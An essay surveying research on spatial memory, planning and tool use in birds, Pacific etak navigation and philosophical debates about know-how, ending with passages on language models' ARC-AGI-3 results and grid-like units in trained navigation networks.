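In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) tested whether crows with different prior practice could use one tool to get another. Three crows had pulled tools out of tubes with their bills beforehand and three had not. The hardest condition required a 6 cm stick to get a 10 cm one, the 10 cm stick to get a 20 cm one, and the 20 cm stick to reach the food. The practised crows used tools in sequence from their first trials, whereas the others used one tool to extract another on only 4 of their first 20 trials between them. Across two experiments, five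 of seven crows used tools in sequence, and four repeatedly solved the three-tool problem. Practice on every part of the task helped but wasn't necessary. The crows' choices of tool ruled out random poking, but the team found no firm evidence that the crows planned or reasoned by analogy.

A crow could also solve such problems one step at a time, by reacting to whatever it sees next. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) prevented this by using a wooden screen so that a crow at one stage could not see the others. The crow could use a stick to pull an object out of a tube, or a stone to collapse a platform and release whatever was on it. In one version, it had to use a stick to get a stone, ignore a second stick, and then use the stone to get meat. Of the 11 crows that began with this version, four reached the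 criterion of 16 correct choices in 20 with few errors, and four more reached it within 43 trials.

The second experiment mixed these trials with others in which the crow started with a stone and needed to take it straight to the food. Four of eight crows passed. They couldn't pass by carrying a tool round the screen and looking before deciding, because the team counted that as an error.

Gruber and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead. The screen rules out visual feedback between the stages, and the crows must have remembered what lay where, but this doesn't show that they planned. In the third experiment, crows with a stick had to choose between a stone in a tube and a stone on a platform, and three crows chose correctly on 16 to 18 of the first 20 trials. A habit of taking sticks to tubes would have produced the same choices, even if the crows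 weren't thinking ahead to the meat. The mixed trials are harder to explain this way, but the crows had already practised two of the three types, so a short list of learned rules might have been enough.

The crows also did worse whenever they had to start with a stone. The team suggests that stones may be harder to hold, or less familiar, since these crows use sticks in the wild but not stones. If so, how well a crow plans depends partly on the object it has to handle.

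### Stones in a tube of water

In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow raises the water in a pitcher by dropping in stones. In the laboratory version, meat floats on a cork in a tube, just out of reach. The birds first learn to drop stones down a tube onto a collapsing platform, so dropping stones in the test doesn't show insight. Researchers look instead at which objects and tubes the birds choose.

Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, gave New Caledonian crows six such choices. Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, repeated the tests with some changes. The table shows the share of choices or dropped objects that went to the more useful option. Four to six crows completed each test.

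| Useful option and alternative | Jelbert and colleagues | Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Water, not sand | 76% | 74% |
| Sinking object, not floating | 88% | 85% |
| Solid object, not hollow | 89% | 95% |
| Narrow tube, not wide (equal water levels) | 39% | 64% |
| Wide tube with high water, not narrow with low | 87% | 79% |
| Tube joined to the food tube by a hidden pipe, not an unconnected one | 49% | 47% |
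| The same, with the pipe visible | – | 44% |

The 39 per cent understates how well the crows did. The wide tube took about seven objects to fill and the narrow one only two, so a crow that chose at random would still drop more into the wide tube. On the first drop of each trial, Jelbert's crows chose the narrow tube 56 per cent of the time, which is no clear preference. Logan's team supplied only four objects, too few to succeed with the wide tube. Under those conditions, four of six crows preferred the narrow tube, and three of those four switched when its water was too low to be useful.

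In the test with the pipe, the meat floats in a tube too narrow for stones, and the bird has to drop them into a neighbouring tube. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the crows failed because they had some idea of how water should behave, and the hidden connection contradicted it. But showing the pipe to Logan's crows didn't help. One crow had passed the hidden version, in which colours marked the tubes, and failed once the colours were gone. (The crows rarely bent down to look at the pipe.)

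In the most damaging control, Logan's team gave crows the solid and hollow objects, which weighed the same, to drop onto a platform where both worked equally well. The crows chose solid objects 95 per cent of the time. They may like handling things that resemble the stones they trained with. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* reports that such preferences affect crows' choices in the water tasks but not children's. A preference for certain objects can't explain why crows choose water over sand, because the stones are the same for both tubes.

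That choice could come from learning during the test. Ghirlanda and Lind (2017), in *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, re-analysed 23,928 choices by 36 birds. They found strong evidence of trial-and-error learning in many tasks and of an initial preference in only a few. They argue that ordinary learning can explain both the birds' failures and their successes.

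Jelbert and colleagues describe crows in earlier experiments that quickly learned to prefer large stones and water-filled tubes when these choices raised the food, but failed to learn when the stones and tubes only marked where food was. These birds seem to learn more easily when the cue is physically relevant. They may understand causes, or they may have inherited a readiness to learn some connections and not others.

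Visual feedback is another possible explanation, because each useful stone brings the meat visibly closer. *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* shows that children can succeed without it, and an opaque tube could test whether birds can too. The common claim that crows match children aged five to seven also needs care, because children usually get 3 to 5 trials in which to learn and birds get 15 to 20, as *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children's acquisition* points out.

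### What, where and when

Some of the best evidence for a rich memory in birds comes from scrub-jays, which hide food and return for it later. In *Episodic-like Memory during Cache Recovery by Scrub Jays* (1998), Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide peanuts and wax worms in sand. Jays prefer the worms, but only while they are fresh. The birds hid one food, hid the other 120 hours later, and could search for both 4 hours after that. By then, worms hidden second were 4 hours old and good to eat, while worms hidden first were 124 hours old and had rotted.

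Jays that had experienced this searched mainly for worms in the first case and for peanuts in the second. The researchers had removed all the food and changed the sand before the tests, so smell couldn't have guided the birds.

The researchers had always replaced a second group's old worms with fresh ones, and these jays still went for the worms after 124 hours. They remembered where the worms were, so forgetting doesn't explain the first group's behavior. Jays can also combine a memory of a cache with something they learn later, which they couldn't do by following a fixed rule such as ignoring worms when the memory of hiding them is faint. In a 2003 experiment, Clayton, Yu and Dickinson let jays hide crickets and only afterwards gave them new information about how fast crickets rot. The jays then changed where they searched.

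In *Avian Cognition*, McMillan, Hahn and colleagues report that magpies and chickadees also remember what they hid and when. Clayton and Dickinson chose the term "episodic-like" because human episodic memory includes reliving an event, and nobody knows whether jays do this.

### Choosing a tool for later

*Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (2017), by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, reports tests of planning in ravens, which don't regularly use tools in the wild. Five ravens learned to open a puzzle box with a stone tool. The researchers took the box away, later offered the birds a tray holding the tool and three useless objects, and brought the box back 15 minutes after the birds chose. The ravens took the tool in about 80% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They did about as well with a token they could swap for food, and they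 still succeeded when the wait was 17 hours.

The tool had already brought the ravens food many times, and the other objects never had. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that a raven might pick the tool because it had come to value the tool, without thinking about the box. In *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (2018), Johan Lind simulated a learner that comes to find objects linked to food rewarding in themselves, and the simulation reproduced the ravens' results.

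A later paper, *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), added the obvious control by making several objects valuable and varying which one the crows needed. A crow saw which apparatus held food, chose among five objects 5 minutes later, and reached the apparatus 10 minutes after that. Three of the four crows tested changed their choice to suit the apparatus. A general preference for one tool can't explain this, but the crows could have learned which tool went with each apparatus and remembered which apparatus they had seen with food. The sample is also tiny, because only four of the nine crows had passed the training.

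### Why matching behaviour is not proof

Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think these disputes persist because of how researchers pose the question. An experimenter predicts what an animal with a certain representation would do, then observes the animal doing it. That shows the behaviour is consistent with the representation, but other mechanisms might also produce it.

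Let B be the behaviour, R the explanation that involves a representation, and S a simpler one. Observing B multiplies the odds of R against S by P(B | R) / P(B | S). If both explanations predict the behaviour equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The ravens' choice of the familiar tool is close to this case. The jays' change of plan after new information about crickets is much more informative, because a fixed rule gives no reason to expect it.

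Behaviour can't logically prove that a bird has an internal representation, just as observations can't prove any other hidden cause, but experiments can rule out other explanations one by one. The control group of jays ruled out forgetting, and the wooden screen ruled out feedback between stages. There is good evidence that these birds keep track of things they can't currently sense, as an experienced starling does with its learned map, but much less evidence that they try out actions in their heads before choosing one.

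Barton and Barrett would dispute even the first conclusion, because they doubt that animals need representations to be influenced by absent things. They also reject treating associative learning as the alternative to cognition. Modern theories of associative learning allow animals to learn complicated relations among events, so even if association explains a jay's choice, something in its brain may still represent the worm.

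Their objection to comparing species is stronger. Performance on a problem-solving test always depends partly on the body. Human babies who fail a standard hidden-object search test can pass it when researchers put weights on their arms or stand them up. Similarly, the water apparatus is far larger relative to a crow than to a child. A child can see all of it at once and use both hands, while a crow has to look at one part at a time and carry everything in its bill.

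### Clark's nutcracker

Clark's nutcracker, a corvid from the mountains of western North America, is most impressive for its spatial memory. Each autumn it buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in thousands of separate places, and it lives on them through the winter and spring. Stephen Vander Wall showed in 1982 that it finds them by remembering landmarks. When he moved the landmarks in part of an arena by 20 cm, the birds dug about 20 cm away from their seeds. In *Long-Term Spatial Memory in Clark's Nutcracker* (1992), Russell Balda and Alan Kamil found that the birds could still locate caches better than chance after 285 days. Nobody has tested humans on the same task, but a person would probably need notes to find that many caches.

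Nutcrackers can also learn how places relate to each other. In 1997, Kamil and Juli Jones trained nutcrackers to find a seed buried halfway between two landmarks, varying the distance between them. The birds then found the midpoint at distances they hadn't seen in training, much as the reed warblers applied what they had learned to unfamiliar magnetic values. McMillan and colleagues describe similar flexibility in how nutcrackers weigh cues. The birds normally rely on an object's position in the room more than on a nearby landmark, but they learn to use the landmark if experimenters keep moving the goal.

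The nutcrackers' advantage seems to disappear outside spatial tasks. In 1995, Deborah Olson and colleagues tested how well four species of seed-caching corvid remembered positions and, separately, colours. The nutcrackers did better than the others on positions but not on colours. If a better general memory explained their skill at finding seeds, they should have done better on both.

The scrub-jay may show a similar split. *Western scrub-jays do not appear to attend to functionality in Aesop's Fable experiments* examines whether the jay's flexibility extends beyond caching. In the water tasks, it appeared not to. Skill with tools doesn't reliably carry over to other problems either. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) reports that woodpecker finches that use tools did no better than those that don't on physical problems that didn't involve tools. New Caledonian crows, however,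 did outperform a relative that doesn't use tools.

### Migrants and residents

*Brain Size, Innovative Propensity and Migratory Behaviour in Temperate Palaearctic Birds* (2005), by Daniel Sol, Louis Lefebvre and José Rodríguez-Teijeiro, compares migratory birds with year-round residents. The researchers measured innovation by collecting published reports of birds eating a new food or getting food in a new way. Among the songbirds and their relatives in the study, resident species tended to have larger brains for their body size and more reported innovations than migratory ones. Residents also innovated more in winter, when food is scarce. Sol and his colleagues suggest that species have to migrate if they are not flexible enough to survive a northern winter.

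People may see more innovations in residents because residents are there all year. That bias can't affect brain size, though, and *Light Enough to Travel or Wise Enough to Stay?* (2016), Orsolya Vincze's study of 1,466 species, confirmed that birds that migrate further have smaller brains for their size. Part of the reason may be unrelated to intelligence. Brain tissue adds weight and uses a lot of energy, so long flights may favour a lighter brain, which would fit Vincze's finding that the relationship held even among long-distance migrants alone. Among residents and short-distance migrants, species in harsher environments tended to have larger brains, which fits Sol's explanation.

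Migrants can still have the better memory for places. In *Long-Term Memory for a Life on the Move* (2003), Claudia Mettke-Hofmann and Eberhard Gwinner compared garden warblers with closely related Sardinian warblers, which don't migrate. They report that the garden warblers remembered for at least 12 months which place had held food, while the Sardinian warblers remembered for only two weeks.

Nothing here suggests that species that navigate better also innovate more. If anything, the birds that travel furthest are the ones people least often see innovating. But two species are too few to support a general rule, and the distance a bird flies doesn't measure how skilfully it navigates.

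### Looking for a general factor

Ability also varies within a species, and the same individuals might do well at everything. Ben Ashton and colleagues gave four tasks to 56 wild Australian magpies, which aren't corvids (*Cognitive Performance Is Linked to Group Size and Affects Fitness in Australian Magpies*, 2018). The birds had to reach round a transparent barrier, learn which colour marked food, relearn when the colours swapped, and remember where food was hidden. Magpies that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, including the spatial one, and a single statistical component accounted for well over half of the variation in performance. Birds from larger groups scored higher, and females that scored higher raised more young.

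If *k* tasks all correlate with each other by the same amount *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. Even four unrelated tasks would therefore give 25 per cent. To reach 60 per cent, the four tasks must have a substantial correlation of about 0.47.

Other studies have found weaker correlations between tasks. Rachael Shaw and colleagues gave six tasks to New Zealand robins in 2015, and the first component accounted for about a third of the variation in scores, which implies an average correlation of only 0.2. In *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?* (2020), Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations from many animals and found an average of 0.185. At that level, a bird's score on one task accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in another.

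A later study of magpies by Lizzie Speechley and colleagues (2024) again found that birds in larger groups learned better. It used only one learning task, so it supports the effect of group size but doesn't test the general factor. Even a strong correlation between scores on different tasks could arise because hungry or bold birds try harder at everything. As with human test scores, the causes of differences between individuals may not explain differences between species.

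### Counting neurons

In *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds had on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, because their neurons are smaller and closer together. They dissolved the brains of 28 species into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei that came from neurons. Brain size is therefore a misleading guide to birds' intelligence, though people once dismissed birds as unintelligent partly because their brains are small.

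Corvids and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that in mammals includes the cortex. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, yet its pallium has some 1.2 billion neurons, about as many as the cortex of a capuchin monkey, whose brain is nearly four times as heavy.

In 2022, Sol and colleagues estimated neuron counts for 111 bird species and found that species with more neurons in the pallium had more recorded innovations. Barton and Barrett warn against treating neuron counts as a measure of intelligence. They compare this to judging engines by their size, which may predict acceleration but explains little about how different engines work, especially if some power cars and others aircraft.

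Having a large number of neurons may help a bird invent new ways of feeding, but birds evidently don't need that many to find a distant home. The goldcrest, a migrant that weighs about five grams, crosses the North Sea. Its whole brain has about 164 million neurons, more than twice as many as a mouse's but far fewer than a raven's. The homing pigeon has less than a tenth as many neurons in its pallium as the raven.

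## Pacific navigators and human practical skill

In 1976, Mau Piailug guided a sailing canoe from Hawai‘i to Tahiti, more than 2,250 nautical miles (about 4,170 km), without instruments or charts at sea. He was a master navigator from Satawal, a small atoll in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia. The voyage was about a third as long as the willow warblers' migration, so trained people can come much closer to matching the birds than most of us could. But Piailug had learned his method from other people and could put much of it into words. His case can therefore help show how much of a skill consists of knowing facts, which birds and ants can't.

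Some Western writers doubted that anyone could navigate like this. The historian Andrew Sharp argued that errors would build up too fast for traditional navigation to work between islands more than 300 miles apart. (Miles in this section are nautical.) In the 1970s, Caroline Islanders resumed sailing to the Mariana Islands, across more than 400 miles of open ocean. Finney describes how they do it in *Nautical Cartography and Traditional Navigation in Oceania*. He also helped start the experimental voyages that took Piailug to Tahiti.

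### Stars, swells and birds

A Carolinian navigator divides the horizon into 32 points and names them after the stars that rise or set there. A star rises at the same point every night, so a navigator who knows which star rises over the destination can steer towards that star while it is low. The points are 11.25 degrees apart, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length.

Teachers lay out the compass points in lumps of coral, with a small canoe of coconut leaves in the middle. On Woleai Atoll, students first recite the points in order, then learn which point is the return course for each. After that, they imagine one island after another at the centre of the compass and list what lies along every star course from it. If a course leads to no island or reef, the list may include a whale, a lone bird or an area full of sharks instead. Two navigators who had the same teacher knew the lists for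 18 islands between them.

When cloud hides the stars, or the sun is too high to give a direction, the navigator steers by the swells. Distant winds and storms produce these long, regular swells, and the navigator notes their angle to the stars while the sky is clear. In the Marshall Islands, further east, sailors rely on swells even more. Alson Kelen, a Marshallese sailor, prefers to set out after sunset so that he can feel every movement, and says his people "navigate with their stomach", according to Island Innovation's *Voyage Into the Art of Finding One's Way at Sea* (2025).

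Low atolls can't be seen from more than 10 to 12 miles away. Terns, noddies and boobies make them easier to find, because these birds fish at sea by day and sleep on land. Those with chicks to feed seldom go more than 40 miles from home in any numbers.

### The etak system on one crossing

Carolinian navigators use a system called etak to track their progress between losing sight of one island and seeing the first birds of the next. The navigator chooses a reference island off to one side of the route, usually too far away to see, and imagines that the canoe is still while the island slides backwards beneath the star points on the horizon. Each time the island moves from one star point to the next, the canoe has completed one segment, also called an etak.

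The uninhabited atoll of West Fayu is 55 miles north of Satawal, and the reference island for the voyage is Lamotrek, 35 miles west of the route. At the start, Lamotrek lies under the point where the star Gamma Aquilae sets, a little north of west. The first etak ends when Lamotrek lies under setting Altair, which is due west on the star compass. A canoe sailing due north has to cover 35 × tan 11.25°, or about 7 miles, for the bearing to change by 11.25°, which takes an hour and three quarters at 4 knots. Lamotrek then moves under five more setting points, named after Beta Aquilae, Orion's Belt, Corvus, Antares and Shaula, by which time West Fayu should be in sight.

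The same calculation gives lengths of about 7, 7.5, 9, 11.5 and 17.5 miles for the other five segments. (The total is about 4 miles too long, so the real course and bearings must differ slightly from this simplified version.) Because an etak can be about 7 miles long at one end of a crossing and 17.5 at the other, it can't be a unit of distance like the mile, though Western researchers were tempted to treat it as one.

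The navigator can't see the reference island, so he uses his speed and the time he has been sailing to infer when its bearing has reached a new point. The island therefore gives him a way to do path integration, as the desert ant does, but no new information about where he is.

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist, suggested how this could work without trigonometry. A German researcher had reported in 1911 that navigators think of the horizon as a straight line. If that line runs parallel to the course, the reference island moves along it in exact proportion to the canoe's progress, so when the canoe is halfway to its goal, the island is halfway between its first and last positions. On a 100-mile crossing at just over 4 knots, which takes about 24 hours, the navigator could expect the island to be under one star in the late afternoon and under another just after sunrise. If the wind dropped,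 he would expect it to reach each star later. In *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, Hutchins says he believes this account is adequate but can't be sure, because he never sailed with the navigators.

Imagining that the islands move also makes the problem simpler. The stars keep the same bearings however far the canoe travels in a night, so if the navigator imagines the canoe as still too, only the islands have to move. Hutchins and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made this argument in 1984. The navigators know that islands don't move, just as people who talk about sunrise know that the Earth turns. They can also picture the islands from above, and drew maps for early European explorers when asked. But etak suits someone in a canoe, who has no dry place to spread out a chart, as Stephen Thomas remarks in a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2018).

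### Etak and the chart

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Hutchins compared etak with Western navigation by chart and compass.

| | Etak | Chart and compass |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Star points | Compass bearings in degrees |
| Progress | Movement of a reference island under the stars | Nautical miles, from speed and time |
| What moves | The islands | The vessel |
| Viewpoint | From the canoe | From above |
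| Where the estimate is kept | In the navigator's head | On paper |

Both systems work out a position from direction, speed and time, and both have to allow for currents. *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, a UC San Diego guide for students, summarises Hutchins's view that the two compute similar things but represent them very differently. This gives some support to Newell and Simon's idea that the same process can run in different media. But the etak representation depends on the body, since it is built around what a person sees from a canoe.

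Etak also relies on bodily information. With years of practice, navigators learn to estimate their speed by watching the water flow past or listening to it rush along the hull, much as the ant uses its legs to measure how far it has walked.

Other features of etak are abstract. On the long crossing to the Marianas, where no real island is well placed to serve as a reference point, navigators use imaginary "ghost islands". Steering by one is representation-hungry in the same way as thinking about unicorns, because the navigator has to represent something that doesn't exist.

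Piailug also applied the method to an ocean he had never sailed. Before he left Hawai‘i, Finney's group showed him charts of the eastern Pacific and discussed its winds and currents. He chose the Marquesas, about 400 miles east of the route, as his reference island. The voyage was five times as long as any he had made before. After 30 days at sea, he told the crew they would soon see the Tuamotu atolls, and they reached one that night. He needed other people to supply the local facts, but he could use those facts in a system he had learned on much shorter crossings between other islands.

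Etak can also go wrong when the navigator misjudges a current. In 1980, Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian whom Piailug had coached, navigated the same canoe to Tahiti. Near the equator, a narrow current pushed it 90 miles west without his noticing. For a while his estimate of his position was wrong in the same way as a displaced desert ant's. Later he overestimated another current, and the second error happened to cancel the first. The researchers learned this only afterwards, from satellite tracking.

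### Gladwin and the intelligence test

The anthropologist Thomas Gladwin studied navigation on the Carolinian atoll of Puluwat partly because of his interest in poor children in Western schools. The abstract of his *East Is a Big Bird* (1970) describes the islanders' system as sophisticated and complex, yet predicts that a Puluwatan "would score low on a standardized intelligence test". Gladwin wanted to know how both could be true.

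His answer, Stahl reports in *Cognitive Processes in Navigation*, is that plainly intelligent behaviour can come from ways of thinking very different from those accepted in the West. A Puluwat navigator learns the special marks of 55 sea routes and can recall each item separately when he needs it. At sea, he constantly updates his estimate of his position by combining each new piece of information with what he already has. He has little interest in theory that has no practical use. None of this helps much with a test of unfamiliar written problems. For the reviewer in *East is a Big Bird*, the pivotal idea is that you can't tell from a score how someone reached an answer.

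Stahl found a similar way of thinking in Mark Twain's account of Mississippi steamboat pilots. An apprentice had to memorise 1,200 miles of river in both directions, by day and by night, and recognise by feel things nobody could explain to him. Stahl attributes the resemblance to the way people think in traditional societies. A simpler explanation is that both jobs required people to remember a lot of local detail while steering.

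Gladwin's case is good evidence that someone can reason well at sea and still do badly on a test, but it doesn't show that the tests measure nothing general. Navigators have years of training, and the Puluwatans who learn navigation fastest might also be quick to learn other things. To find out, a researcher would have to compare Puluwatans with each other on tasks familiar to all of them. According to Arvidson (2009), Howard Gardner, who proposed several separate intelligences, also used the Puluwat navigator as an example. But one accomplished group can't show whether the abilities behind its skill are separate.

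### Is knowing how a matter of knowing facts?

Navigators memorise many facts, but the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that no skill could consist of knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes his argument, known as the regress. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider some relevant truth, such as a rule for doing the thing well. People can also consider a truth intelligently or stupidly. They might, for example, stupidly choose a rule that doesn't fit the situation. To consider a truth intelligently, they would first have to consider another truth, and before that another, so they would never act. Ryle concluded that we can't define knowing how in terms of knowing that something is the case.

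Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposite view in *Knowing How* (2001). They pointed out that the regress needs two premises. The first is that whenever people do something, they use knowledge of how to do it. This is plausible only for intentional actions, since a navigator digests food without knowing how. The second is that whenever people use their knowledge of a fact, they contemplate that fact. If contemplating is an intentional action, the second premise is false, because people constantly use facts without deliberately calling them to mind. If contemplating isn't intentional, the first premise doesn't apply to it and the regress stops.

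On their view, knowing how to do something means knowing, of a particular way of doing it, that it is a way for you to do it. You must also know this practically, in a way that could guide your action. In *Against Intellectualism*, Noë (2005) doesn't defend Ryle's regress as it stands but thinks a similar argument succeeds.

The navigator's knowledge partly supports each side. Much of it consists of ordinary facts, such as that Lamotrek lies under setting Gamma Aquilae from Satawal. Ryle's point applies when the navigator has to use such facts. He must decide whether the sound of the water means 4 knots or 3. If he needed a rule for that, he would need another rule for when to apply the first, so at some stage he must simply hear how fast the canoe is going.

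Stanley and Williamson can accept this, since they deny that using a fact requires a separate act of contemplation. They can say that the navigator knows that *this* is how to judge speed. But a passenger beside him who learns that this sound means 4 knots may know that fact and still be unable to judge the speed the next day. The passenger lacks the practical manner of knowing, which seems very close to the ability Ryle meant.

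In his later book *Know How* (2011), Stanley argued that automatic mechanisms can apply the relevant facts, which would end the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that this can't adequately explain skilful action. For the navigator, the worry would be that a master and a student may have memorised the same lists, in which case much of the difference between them lies in those mechanisms. A related difficulty comes from the medical case of a man known as Henry M., who after brain surgery couldn't retain new facts but could still acquire new skills. Stanley and Williamson's defenders would have to say that he learned facts he couldn't report.

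### Dreyfus, McDowell and the expert at sea

Hubert Dreyfus went further than Ryle. In *Overcoming the Myth of the Mental* (2006) and related work, he argued that experts at their best don't use rules, concepts or mental representations at all. A learner driver thinks about when to change gear, while an experienced one responds to the feel of the engine. Dreyfus held that the same is true of a master playing very fast chess. He inferred that experts generally can't give reasons for what they do, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*.

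Dreyfus was arguing against John McDowell, who thinks that our conceptual abilities are at work throughout our experience and action. In *Response to McDowell* (2007), Dreyfus quotes McDowell's reply that Dreyfus has assumed that thought is detached from activity, which is the idea McDowell rejects. McDowell thinks that a person absorbed in an action can exercise concepts in performing it without stopping to think about them.

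Dreyfus's description fits the person steering at night, who feels a swell lift the canoe and changes the pressure on the paddle before thinking about it. It doesn't fit etak. Piailug estimated his position relative to islands well out of sight, and he could tell his crew what they would see next. Thompson's estimate was wrong after the current moved him, so it counts as a representation by the standard applied to the ant. Masters regularly use etak on routine crossings, which counts against a reply Dreyfus might give, that navigators think like this only when something unusual interrupts their flow.

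McDowell has less trouble with etak, because the navigator has the concepts of an island, a star course and a segment, and uses them as he sails. The feel of the swell is harder for McDowell, because a navigator asked how he knew the canoe had turned might only be able to say that it had started to roll like *this*. McDowell could count that as an exercise of concepts, but if so little is enough, it is hard to imagine a human skill that would count against his view.

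### Instruments, teachers and whose competence it is

Almost all Carolinian navigators now use a magnetic compass by day, when steering by the sun or swells is difficult, though they still name its bearings after stars. At night they usually steer by the stars, because a steady star is easier to follow than a swinging needle.

A satellite receiver changes much more than a compass does. It would have shown Thompson his 90-mile drift at once, and someone with a few minutes' practice could have read it. With a receiver and a chart, a person of ordinary ability can fix a position in mid-ocean more accurately than Piailug could, and can do it anywhere on Earth, though they might still be unable to sail the canoe.

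Hutchins would give at least some of the credit to the whole system, not just to the receiver or the people who designed it. He studied navigation on large naval ships, where one person usually does the work. He explains that the calculations may be too much for one person near a harbour, so a team shares them. Hutchins argues that such a team has cognitive properties that differ from those of its members.

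The "unaided" navigator also depends on other people. Piailug didn't invent the star compass or etak, and he couldn't have worked out all the star courses alone. Fernandez-Velasco and Spiers, in *Wayfinding across ocean and tundra*, describe traditional navigation as an integrated set of methods that uses environmental cues and tools and is part of a wider culture. Herbert Simon observed that an ant's winding path across a beach reflects the beach more than the ant. Hutchins agrees, in a passage reproduced on Douban, a Chinese book site, but adds that the environments of human thinking are "artificial through and through".

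Even so, Piailug differs from the person with the receiver because he carried the method in his memory, could adapt it to a new ocean and taught it to Thompson. If the receiver fails, its user can't work out the position again without some other skill. So whose competence it is depends on why we are asking. If we want to know whether the canoe will reach Tahiti, we should judge the crew and their equipment together, but to know what one crew member could do on another boat with other equipment, we have to ask what that person has learned.

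Some people in debates about AI argue that general intelligence consists in building such instruments. Most people who use a satellite receiver couldn't build one, so on that view much of the intelligence belongs to the engineers and scientists who made the receiver possible.

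## Language models and robots that learn

A language model is an AI system that learns mainly by predicting text, and developers now usually train it further to reason through problems and use software tools. It can do well on the kind of written test that Gladwin expected Puluwat islanders to fail, but unlike a warbler, it has no body to keep alive or bring home. If general intelligence needs a body, language models should be bad at something important, and giving them bodies should help.

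### Games without instructions

A model might do well on a familiar kind of problem because its training included similar ones, so new problems are a better test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without preparation. When the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.37 per cent.

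That score compares how many actions the AI and a person need to finish each level, so it is not the share of games the model solved. If the person needs *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, up to a maximum of 1. An AI that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time the AI spends computing between them does not affect its score.

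Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the "Standard harness", software that shows each model the game, passes back its moves and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. With a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Both scores come from the same model, so the difference depends on what the software lets it remember, much as a navigator's performance can depend on having a chart.

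ARC Prize's *Results* lists even newer models from November 2026, with GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. It also lists the original GPT-6 at 99.95, so the new scores are probably comparable with Astra's 99.9 per cent rather than its 62.7.

Astra's notes look a lot like the symbol systems that Newell and Simon described. In one entry, Astra recorded that on turn 5 the player's piece was at (24, 20), carried nothing and faced west. Astra updated such entries as the game changed and used them to plan several moves ahead. The program that writes the notes is a neural network with no obvious symbols inside it, but it evidently does well when it can write symbols down.

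Earlier systems were much more rigid. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had written it a strategy, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Even now, skill at one kind of abstract puzzle doesn't guarantee skill at another. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test, where the solver infers a rule from finished examples, but 2.55 per cent on the interactive games.

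ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and doesn't claim that Astra has reached AGI. Office work is a little more like life. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the new Astra answered 62.5 per cent of a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, and got the rest wrong at least once. Still, the best of these systems can now solve new abstract problems.

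### Maps in trained agents

Navigation seems a more likely weakness for a system without a body. Before researchers tested language models on it, they trained other neural networks to navigate, and some of those networks developed internal states that resemble an animal's mental map.

The best-known case involves grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as a rat moves about. Each cell's places form a triangular lattice across the floor. In *Vector-based Navigation Using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on path integration, which here meant calculating a simulated animal's position and heading from its speed and turning. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed a similar lattice, although nobody had designed them to.

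Banino's team then put the network into an agent that searched simulated mazes for a goal. When doors that had been closed during training were opened, the agent took the shortcut. Silencing the most grid-like units harmed its performance more than silencing the same number of random units. These results seemed to explain why mammals have grid cells. A system that learns to path-integrate would develop them because they help it work out direct routes.

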